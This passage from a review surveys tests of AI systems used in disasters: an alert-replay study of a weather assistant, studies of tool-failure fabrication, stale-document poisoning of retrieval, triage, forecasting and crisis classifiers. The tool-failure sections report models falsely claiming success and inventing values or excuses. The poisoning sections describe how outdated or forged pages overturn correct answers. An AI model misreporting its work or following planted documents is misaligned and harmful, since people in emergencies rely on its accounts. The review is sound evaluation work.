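Early tests of language models on disaster questions mostly left out current conditions. As Fadurudeen describes it, DisasterQA (2024) measured models' accuracy and confidence on disaster-response questions from online sources. In another early exercise, emergency managers rated ChatGPT's advice on protecting oneself from hazards such as floods and hurricanes, and found it accurate but incomplete. They rated its advice on insurance highest and its advice on evacuation lowest, which is unsurprising, since evacuation routes can change faster than insurance rules. Fadurudeen, who reviewed earlier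 work through abstracts, found no test that had checked a model's answers against real official alerts from the time.

### Replaying real weather alerts

Fadurudeen began the study after a version of the Stormwise assistant that couldn't see alerts said there were none during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, although the US National Weather Service had issued two. To find out how often this happens, Fadurudeen logged official alerts for 67 cities over four days in October 2026 and saved them, with the weather at the time, as 117 fixed cases. An alert was active in 69 cases, 32 were US locations with no alert, and 16 were locations that the weather service doesn't cover.

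Fadurudeen then replayed every case through five versions of the assistant. The production version received the alerts and its normal prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each question. Another version received the alerts with a plainer, neutral prompt. Two others used the neutral prompt without the alerts, and one of these also had an instruction to say that it had no access to live alerts and to point people to official sources. The last version sent the model only a one-line question about how to prepare in the named place. Fadurudeen hid the version labels and sorted all 342 answers to the alert cases by hand.

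| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Alarm of "moderate" or higher on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, instruction to disclose the gap | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
| One-line question only | 0 of 69 | no rating | no rating |

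In all 69 cases in the bottom row, the model asked what the user was preparing for and gave no guidance, so the zero is not evidence of good performance.

Access to the alerts made a very large difference. Without them, the model described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat in more than a third of cases. It never repeated the Tucson mistake of denying that an alert existed, so all of the false reassurance was implicit. Users may find this harder to catch because there is no specific claim about alerts to look up.

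The production version showed this failure in none of its 66 answers, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 5.5%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of one in twenty. It handled the alert properly in 58 answers, played it down in three, addressed the wrong hazard in four and gave one non-answer. Without alerts and with the neutral prompt, only 17 of 69 answers handled the hazard properly. Nobody scored whether the recommended steps were good.

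Results from days without alerts show that builders need to do more than connect the model to the alert feed. With the alerts and a neutral prompt, the model still reported some concern in 28 of the 32 cases where the weather service had issued nothing. All but one of those reports were "minor", so this version did nearly as badly as the blind ones if any concern counts as a false alarm, but came close to the production version if only "moderate" or higher counts. The blind versions reported "moderate" or higher concern on almost half of the quiet days. They also sounded calm during more than a third of the alerts, so a user could have learned very little from their tone.

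Part of the production version's better record came from a sentence in its prompt telling the model that if there are no active alerts, it should say so plainly and not invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added this sentence to the neutral prompt, the rate of alarms on quiet days fell from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the production prompt raised the rate only from zero to one case in 32. Something else in the production prompt, or in the form the model fills in, must therefore also suppress false alarms, but Fadurudeen hasn't identified it.

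The instruction to disclose the gap helped little, if at all. Twelve of the 69 answers admitted that the assistant couldn't see alerts, but 31 still described calm or the absence of a threat, compared with 26 without the instruction. That increase could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the paired cases puts the instruction's true effect between a fall of about 6 percentage points and a rise of about 21 in the share of such answers. This range allows for a small benefit, but not the large one a builder would need. The count of 31 may also be too low, because answers that both disclosed the gap and reassured the user were counted only as disclosures.

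Two earlier measurements had suggested instead that the disclosure instruction reduced false reassurance. In a 16-case pilot, the instruction seemed to eliminate it. Later, an automated measure that searched the answers for telltale phrases put the rate at 5.8% with the instruction and 21.7% without it. Hand labelling showed that this measure had caught only 4 of the 57 real cases, and that 17 of the 21 answers it flagged contained no false reassurance. An agency that monitored its chatbot this way would have concluded that a simple instruction had fixed the problem.

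The replay also exposed two software faults. The weather service periodically broadcasts test messages, and an early version of the dataset contained ten tsunami cases, all of them tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model identified one as a test. The production software doesn't check an alert's status either, so it could show someone a test message as a real warning. Three alert cases also returned no guidance, probably because the answers hit a length limit. This second fault is most likely to affect people in complicated situations, who need longer answers.

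The exact percentages warrant caution. Fadurudeen was the only rater, had built the system and had entered it in a hackathon with prize money. In a simpler first round of labelling, 9.1% of the production version's answers were classed as false reassurance, but the figure fell to zero under categories written afterwards. Fadurudeen discloses this and argues that the six reclassified answers had named the real alert or hazard, even if some minimised it. Counting all six as failures would still leave the production version far ahead of the blind versions.

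The sample is also narrow. All the answers came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 69 alert cases came from only 59 independent events. None of the alerts had the highest severity rating, "extreme". The computer that logged them was asleep for 77% of the collection period, so the dataset is probably missing many short-lived warnings. Flash flood and tornado warnings are typically short, and they leave people the least time to find out that an assistant was wrong.

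### When a tool fails

In Fadurudeen's blind versions, the alerts were missing without any visible failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the more obvious case, in which a model tries to use a tool such as a web search and gets an error. Each of their 100 tasks gives the model a user's request and a record of the failure. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people graded the 3,600 answers.

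With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of answers. An instruction to disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims cut this to 9.3%, and requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%. The share of useful answers rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models weren't just refusing to help.

The effect of the plain instruction varied widely between models. It reduced false claims from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. The rate of false claims also varied with the type of request. In the first three models tested, it was close to zero for neutral requests and 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. The tasks differed in other ways, so the demand may not account for all of that gap. A frightened driver is quite likely to make this kind of demand, for example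 by typing "yes or no, is the river road open?"

Fadurudeen notes the conflict with these results and offers only differences in setting as an explanation: the alerts were real, nothing indicated that they were missing, and the study counted errors in both directions. A third experiment helps explain why it matters whether a model is told that information is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made a model call a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the tool hadn't supplied or declined to give one for a made-up reason. Under a typical prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers in 14.1% of the 688 cases in the main analysis.

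The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its own failure. When the tool returned an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer under that prompt. When the model had to work out the failure for itself, 45.3% of answers were dishonest if the tool reported success but returned a blanked-out value, 18.6% if the data was outdated, and 8.1% if the result was empty.

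That can't fully explain the replay, because the disclosure instruction did tell the model that it couldn't see alerts. The wording probably mattered too. Zhu and colleagues prohibited unsupported claims, whereas Fadurudeen asked the model for an admission, which it could add to a soothing description of the weather. The model also still had to name a main concern and a severity level, which it could base on the current weather. It could accurately report a dry evening in the valley while a flood was on its way from upstream. Nobody has yet replayed the alert cases with the stricter instruction or the four fields, so this remains a conjecture.

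Sethi and colleagues found a remedy almost as effective as the four fields. Requiring the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software can read that line and block the answer. When the line reported a failure, the text below it was honest more than 99% of the time. When the model omitted the line, nearly half of the answers contained fabrications. The instruction has a gap for crisis services because it lists errors, blanks and unreadable text as failures but doesn't mention outdated data.

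They also suggest turning silent failures into explicit errors before the model sees them, though they haven't tested this. In the family's case, if the alert feed last updated an hour ago, the software would give the model an error instead of an empty list. This seems likely to work better than relying on the model to notice that the feed is out of date.

Neither remedy helps if the model never calls the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that needed a tool and 250 that didn't, in fields such as medicine and law. The tools returned values that contradicted what a model might remember, to reveal whether the model had used them. Grok-4.3 did best, using the tool properly in 86.3% of the tasks that needed one, skipping it in 11.8% and ignoring its result in 1.7%. Every model but one skipped the tool more often than it ignored the result.

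A model that calls tools readily can still fail to call one when it needs to. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 78% of the tasks where it was unnecessary, but failed to call one in 24% of the tasks where it was needed. A crisis service can avoid this problem by having its software fetch the alerts for every question, as Stormwise does, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

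Software that looks up the river road may find last spring's page, which says that the road is open. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the effect of such outdated documents in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. For each model, they used only the questions it answered correctly without help, then added one outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong.

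The document overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's when the prompt did not tell them to trust it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger versions did no better overall. With the instruction to follow it, the document overturned 91% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's correct medical answers. In a separate stress test of the newer GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

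The same models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could use retrieved information, but they could not reliably tell which documents still applied. Aid agencies have good reason to tell a chatbot to answer only from their own pages, since this guards against invented advice, but that instruction is close to the one that worsened results the most in these trials. The model also can't know from its training that a road closed this morning, so it has no correct answer to compare with an outdated page.

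In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the guidance was valid in one version and out of date in the other. The answers changed little, even though the documents were dated. When the researchers explicitly told the models when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 cases when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

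An agency can often store the official end date of a legal procedure, but an open road has no such date because police may close it without warning. The agency would have to choose an expiry time for the road information based on how quickly conditions change, as in the staleness formula. The experiment suggests that a large model would follow an explicit limit such as "do not use after noon" but might well overlook "last checked at 8 a.m."

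Better searching can remove some old pages before they reach the model. Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked documents to favour recent ones, which reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top. *HoH* (2025) found that search methods that retrieved fewer outdated passages also missed more of the relevant ones.

Tracking document versions looks more promising. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that VersionRAG, a system that records how each version of a document relates to the others, answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. For the river road, the software would need to record that this morning's notice replaces last spring's page.

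A model can answer less accurately with poorly chosen documents than with none. In *TEMPO* (2026), a test of questions that require reasoning about time, a Llama model scored 77.3 out of 100 without any documents and did worse with every search method tried. A standard keyword search lowered the score by 3.5 points, while ideal documents would have raised it by 3.2. The paper's hypothesis is that documents covering only part of the relevant period mislead the model. The balance between the benefit and harm of searching would be different for a question about current road conditions, which a model can't answer from memory.

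Real searches usually return several documents that disagree. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks. Web search helped every model and raised the best one's score, GPT-5.4's, from 48.6% to 70.1%. When the two leading systems still made errors, the most common reason was that a conflicting page misled them after they had found the information they needed.

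To see which pages did the damage, they gave three models fixed sets of documents instead of live search results. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini show the pattern:

| Documents supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the documents with the right answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a similar but different question | 55.6% |
| With republished old claims and invented ones as well | 43.1% |
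| The same documents with their web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did fairly little harm here. This result probably differs from Ahmed and colleagues' because a correct page was always available alongside the outdated ones, whereas they supplied the outdated document alone. If so, an outdated page about a road is most dangerous after the road closes and before someone publishes the closure. During those hours, a service has to rely on an expiry time or a person who checks the road.

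The models relied heavily on labels, such as web addresses and dates, to judge whether pages were true. When Hu and colleagues swapped the web addresses of true and false pages, accuracy fell by a further 23.6 points, and swapping the dates lowered it by 7.3 points. In a war, a forged evacuation notice carrying the civil defence agency's name would exploit this weakness.

The most useful fix was asking a model to judge each document and discard the bad ones before answering. With the false pages included, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, or from 34.0% to 43.1% when the addresses were hidden. The same step lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%. No method restored accuracy to its level when models saw only the right documents. Adding the false pages may have made some questions unanswerable, although two people who checked 30 of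 the questions found no such case.

### Recognising an emergency

The family might also have a grandmother in the car whose insulin spoiled when the power failed and who has started to vomit. If someone types this along with the question about the road, an accurate answer about the road is not enough, because she needs a doctor. Escalation works only if the system detects that need.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%). NDTV reported that ChatGPT had failed to recognise a medical emergency "in more than half of cases", based on this result.

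Those 64 answers concern only two medical conditions. The tool underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, the dangerous build-up of acids that can follow a lack of insulin, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it made no such mistakes in 128 answers. If the main test had included those four conditions, the overall rate of underrated emergencies would have been 17%. The rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the testers chose, and 17% isn't a better estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

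The tool missed emergencies in which the patient can seem to be coping while getting worse, as in asthma. A stroke, by contrast, is an emergency as soon as the symptoms appear. In one asthma case, the tool identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble but played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A system would make a similar mistake if it judged the river road by the few inches of water on it and ignored how fast the river was rising.

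The tool also chose too high a level in 83 of 128 answers about conditions that people could safely manage at home, mostly by recommending a routine appointment. In borderline cases, remarks from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most of the changed answers stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

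The format of the test may have added to the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reused the original cases, rewrote them as a patient might type them, and changed one test condition at a time. One condition still forced the model to reply with a single letter, which can't express advice such as "see a doctor tomorrow, but go to hospital now if breathing gets harder".

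Other tests had mixed results. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models chose the right level of urgency 89.1% of the time and generally recognised cases that needed immediate hospital care. But half of its 50 cases needed such care, so sending every patient to hospital would have scored 50%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the answers for which they gave a rating, including all 23 that underrated an emergency. A service that escalated only low-confidence answers would have missed all 23.

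ChatGPT Health has a separate guardrail that could catch what the model misses, but it worked erratically. It was meant to show a banner with a crisis line when someone described suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 additional or reworded test cases in this category. In another case, a young man described suicidal thoughts and a method, and the banner appeared in all 16 answers. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger he was in, to the same message, it appeared in none. Messages from a disaster will be full of extra detail of this kind, about roads, relatives and missing documents.

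Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets, covering suicidal thoughts, panic, violence and other crises. Several models responded fairly reliably when the danger was explicit, but all five had trouble with indirect or ambiguous signs and often gave stock replies that didn't fit the person's situation. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-v3.2 produced very few harmful answers, while the other three, including GPT-4o-mini, produced markedly more. A language model did most of the grading, after the researchers compared its judgements with experts'.

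Indirect signs are likely to be common in a disaster, because people often write to a service about something else. The family's message is mainly about a road, and it may mention the grandmother's vomiting only briefly at the end. The phone number in a stock reply can also be outdated if the line has closed or the flood has cut it off. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often the banner appeared, but that can't show whether anyone would have answered a call.

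### From test questions to live use

A frozen case captures a single moment, so a system can pass the replay and still repeat its advice after the danger has changed. To test for this, researchers would have to give the system an evening of changing alerts and road reports and check whether it withdrew its earlier advice. The existing tests cover the fastest-changing conditions least. Hu and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change by the minute, which they think need specialised tools instead of general web search, and Fadurudeen's computer was in sleep mode during many of the short warnings.

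A test also needs correct reference answers, which someone has to keep up to date. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the errors in their reference answers arose because the facts had changed since the answers were written. Those facts typically stay true for days or weeks. Conditions in a flood can change faster, and even the next day an evaluator may be unable to establish whether a particular road was open at 8:40.

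Test messages are usually clearer than real ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues used cases written by clinicians, and they cite controlled studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. They expect performance with real users to be no better than in their test. A chatbot could recover some of the missing information by asking a follow-up question, but single-message tests don't allow this.

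The tests also don't reproduce the mix of questions or the load on the system during a flood. Fadurudeen's three missing answers came from a system handling one case at a time on a working network. If the same fault occurred while thousands of people were asking at once, a family that got no answer would need to know whom to call instead.

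## Tests of forecasting and classification models on events unlike their training data

The official warnings in a live feed depend on forecasts. If the weather service underestimates the flood, the family's assistant will pass on a mild warning or none. Fadurudeen's replay would have scored that answer as correct, because it used the official alerts as ground truth.

Agencies also act on forecasts before anyone asks a question, for example by ordering an evacuation, sending people cash while the shops are still open, or moving blankets and drinking water to a school before the road floods. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that evacuation before a tropical cyclone depends on forecasts of its position and strength several days ahead, including estimates of their uncertainty.

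If acting early costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when the flood comes, acting pays on average when the chance of a flood, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose moving supplies to the school costs 1 and would save 20 in a disaster, so it is worth doing if the chance of disaster is above 5%. Evacuating the valley costs 30 and would save 100, so it is worth doing above 30%. If the true chance is 40% but the model estimates 3%, the agency does neither.

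Forecasting models are vulnerable to distribution shift, which here means an event unlike those in their training data. Several research groups have tested how much it affects the models' performance.

### Deleting the strongest storms

Nobody can test a forecast of an unprecedented storm until the storm arrives, and then there is only one case. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model.

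The usual training data are ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather, from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted from one copy of the data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data, so they also made a control copy that lost a quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones. A third copy lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four copies and five on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

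The winds of one of those storms, Hurricane Lee, rose by 85 miles an hour in one day. Models that had strong cyclones in their training data forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then recovered very slowly, to about Category 3. Results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

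An emergency manager would have had little reason to doubt these forecasts. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat agreement between the runs as a reason for confidence, but here all 255 runs agreed and were wrong. Routine scores wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the models were about as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones.

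The models did better when strong tropical cyclones were missing from the training data for only one ocean. Models trained without the western Pacific's strong cyclones still forecast strengthening in every western Pacific storm tested, and on 3 of the 13 they performed about as well as the fully trained models. Strong storms elsewhere seem to help only if they work in the same way. The training data with no strong tropical cyclones at all still contained plenty of equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour.

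A model may therefore have less trouble forecasting a flood higher than any in the valley's records if its training data include similar floods elsewhere. But Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which they chose partly because it took little enough compute to train 25 times. They expect newer models to have the same limitation with cyclones and leave open whether it applies to other hazards.

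### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested newer models on real record-breaking weather. They identified every point on land outside Antarctica where temperature or wind in 2020 broke the local record for that calendar month, based on data from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of these because it breaks records at neighbouring points. They then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by solving physical equations for the atmosphere.

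Across all weather, the AI models mostly beat HRES, but for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Its advantage was largest at short lead times, when people are deciding whether to evacuate. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts could rarely go far beyond the old record. They also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so an agency that checks one AI forecast against another may learn much less than it expects.

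Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The three AI models each give a single forecast, which their training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a river will reach five metres and a 90% chance that it will stay at one. The average is 1.4 metres, which matches neither outcome. A forecast of 1.4 metres would be unlikely to prompt an evacuation, but a 10% chance of five metres may well be worth acting on. HRES simulates one possible outcome instead of an average, so it can forecast an extreme.

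Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts spread over the possible outcomes. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. Without the correction, records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2's predicted frequency was very close to the true one.

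The size of the AI models' lead depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Those figures use the European centre's own estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast. When checked against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost much of their advantage and fell behind on some measures. Both datasets are standard references, but ERA5 has 622,799 record temperatures for 2022, the European centre's dataset has 795,818, and only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues then used readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but 50 to 52% of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This may be partly because a station measures one spot while a forecast covers a whole grid square. Even so, an agency that planned for the hottest AI forecast would have been unprepared for about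 half of the records.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues give good reason not to rely on a single averaged AI forecast when a record is possible. Wessel and colleagues show that AI ensembles can forecast record heat better than an operational physics-based ensemble, at least in the year they tested, but they accept that their results don't rule out trouble with events beyond the training data. A heat record in one place may resemble heatwaves elsewhere, so forecasting it is a milder test than forecasting a class of storm that was removed entirely from the training data.

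### Where a storm goes, how strong it is and how much it rains

Chalumeau and colleagues tested some of the same AI ensembles on cyclones. For the 2025 season, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual path. WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But it underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. An emergency manager relying on WeatherNext 2 could therefore evacuate the right stretch of coast but send people to a shelter that can't withstand the wind.

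Good average accuracy in forecasting storm tracks can also hide failures on unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Sudden turns matter for evacuation because people may have already moved to a place that was safe on the earlier track.

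Flood forecasting starts with rain, and AI models have forecast some extreme rainfall successfully. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes how GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the amount was about twice the largest in the training data for that region. The proposed explanation is that the models had learned from similar rain elsewhere, which fits what Sun and colleagues found for cyclones. In Hong Kong, a record four rainstorms reached the highest warning level within eight days in 2025. Chan and Kwok (2025), in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China*, report that global AI models captured two major ones, including in forecasts made a week beforehand.

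Researchers can also combine AI and physics-based models. For the North China floods of July 2023, researchers ran a detailed physics-based model of the region and took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather instead of a conventional global model. The review reports that this extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

*MAUSAM* (2025) tested AI weather models in India against observations of the South Asian monsoon and found that they underestimated extreme rain. The models forecast only at six-hour intervals, so they miss much of the variation in between. An hour of heavy rain can flood a riverside road, but a six-hour total may give little sign of it.

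Even with a perfect rain forecast, predicting the height of the river takes another model, of how water runs off the hills and how much the ground absorbs. If the family's river has no gauge, there are no local measurements for training this model or checking it as the water rises, so the forecast has to rely on what the model learned from other rivers. The Dubai result is a reason to think this can work, but it is about rainfall, so it can't be used to work out an error rate for a river.

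### Why new wars are harder to predict than continuing ones

Conflict forecasters have no physics-based model to compare their predictions with. Their most useful information is usually the location of past fighting. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues used two decades of detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors, to predict violence a year ahead. Their models reliably identified places with persistently high violence. An aid agency can use that to plan its budget, but its local staff probably knew about those places already.

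An outbreak in a peaceful country is a much harder problem, as Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, explain, because such outbreaks are rare. The arithmetic shows why. Let π be the share of cases in which war occurs, *s* the share of wars for which the model raises an alarm, and *f* the share of peaceful cases in which it raises one anyway. The chance of war after an alarm is

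$$P(\text{war} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of wars and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without war. Among countries already at war, where fighting might continue in 80% of cases, its alarms are correct 97% of the time. Among peaceful countries, where war might break out in 1% of cases, its alarms are correct only about 7% of the time. The model's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both groups, but war is so rare in the second that false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

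A peaceful country's record of battle deaths also gives a model very little information, since it may be zero every month. Mueller and Rauh instead used news coverage, which can change as tension rises, before anyone has been killed. They summarised more than four million newspaper articles by topic and fed the topics into a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

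An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if prevention is cheap compared with war. Mueller and Rauh built their forecasts into a simplified model of a government that chooses when to intervene. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* estimates that acting before conflict would save over 1 trillion US dollars even if interventions are relatively ineffective, and 13 trillion if they are effective. Those totals depend on the assumed costs of wars and interventions, so they are best read as a reason to accept many false alarms when the response is mediation or extra supplies, though a 7% chance would be a poor reason to tell a whole town to leave.

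*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments and aid organisations increasingly rely on early-warning systems for conflict. Most of these systems give a single number, which can describe very different risks. An expected ten deaths next month could mean steady low-level fighting or a 1% chance of a massacre that kills a thousand. The VIEWS conflict-forecasting project therefore asked researchers to give probabilities for the whole range of possible death tolls. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that 13 teams entered 23 models.

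By the end of June 2024, the entrants had submitted forecasts of deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper on one of the entries, explains that these were true forecasts because nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes. The organisers also collected forecasts for 2018 to 2023, years whose outcomes were already known. A model that does well on the past but badly on the future has probably learned details of particular wars that don't apply to new ones.

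The competition covers only conflicts in which a government is fighting, and each forecast is for one month in either a whole country or a square on a map. The forecasts are detailed enough for deciding where to store supplies, but even if the model scores well, a family can't use them to find out which road will come under fire that night.

### Sorting messages from a new disaster

During a disaster, agencies need to know what people on the ground are reporting. They can use classifiers, which are programs that sort social-media posts into categories such as missing people or damaged infrastructure. Developers train these programs on past disasters, so each new disaster tests whether what the classifier learned applies beyond those events.

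A classifier may learn patterns that are specific to the events in its training data. If most past messages that mentioned Northfield were requests for rescue, it may treat the name as a sign that someone needs rescuing. The name won't help it classify messages about a flood elsewhere. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2025) focuses on such false cues, including place names, hashtags and numbers such as casualty counts.

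Their fix has three parts. During training, they hide some of these cues at random, so that the classifier has to use the rest of the message. They also train a second, small model on the cues alone to absorb the misleading associations, and discard it before use. The classifier also gets separate settings for each type of disaster, so that hurricane data doesn't dominate how it classifies messages about wildfires.

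They tested it on three collections of Twitter posts, with the later disasters kept out of training. The score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of messages placed in a category that belong there, with recall *R*, the share of a category's messages that the classifier finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows the average score across all categories, from 0 to 100. Each category counts equally, so the most urgent ones, which tend to be rare, affect the average as much as common ones.

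| Collection | Ordinary classifier | With cues hidden in training | With the full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID | 68.6 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| CrisisLex | 51.8 | 54.4 | 56.3 |
| TREC-IS | 50.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |

The full repair raised scores by 2.1 to 4.4 points, and on two of the collections, hiding the cues alone produced more than half of that gain. The false cues may have lowered scores by more than the repair recovered. Even the repaired classifiers make far too many mistakes for an agency to treat their output as a complete list of people who need help.

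Larger language models didn't solve the problem in this test. The best of four scored 57.8, 45.3 and 26.6 on the three collections, and took at least 250 times as long per message. The four models were fairly small by current standards and were given only one example for each category, so newer ones may well be more accurate. But speed will still matter when a disaster produces many posts at once.

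The repair also requires someone to specify the type of disaster for the classifier. This is easy for a hurricane, but the right choice is less clear when an earthquake breaks a dam or a town under shelling also floods.

### What a replay of the past leaves out

Tests on past events can give a model information that it wouldn't have had at the time. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the AI models started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that includes observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's official start. HRES used observations from only up to three hours after. The difference favoured the AI models, so it strengthens the finding that HRES forecast record-breaking events better, but the AI models' scores may slightly overstate their accuracy. Conflict data arrive much later than weather data. PRIO notes that the official record of deaths in July 2024 was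 due in August, so a model that relies on the previous month's count can't have it on the first day of the month.

Researchers also choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that had reached hurricane strength and started each forecast 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed. This is a reasonable way to study cyclones, but it leaves out cloud clusters that never became cyclones, so it can't show how often a model would have raised a false alarm. For this reason, the researchers caution against using their results as guidance on operational warnings.

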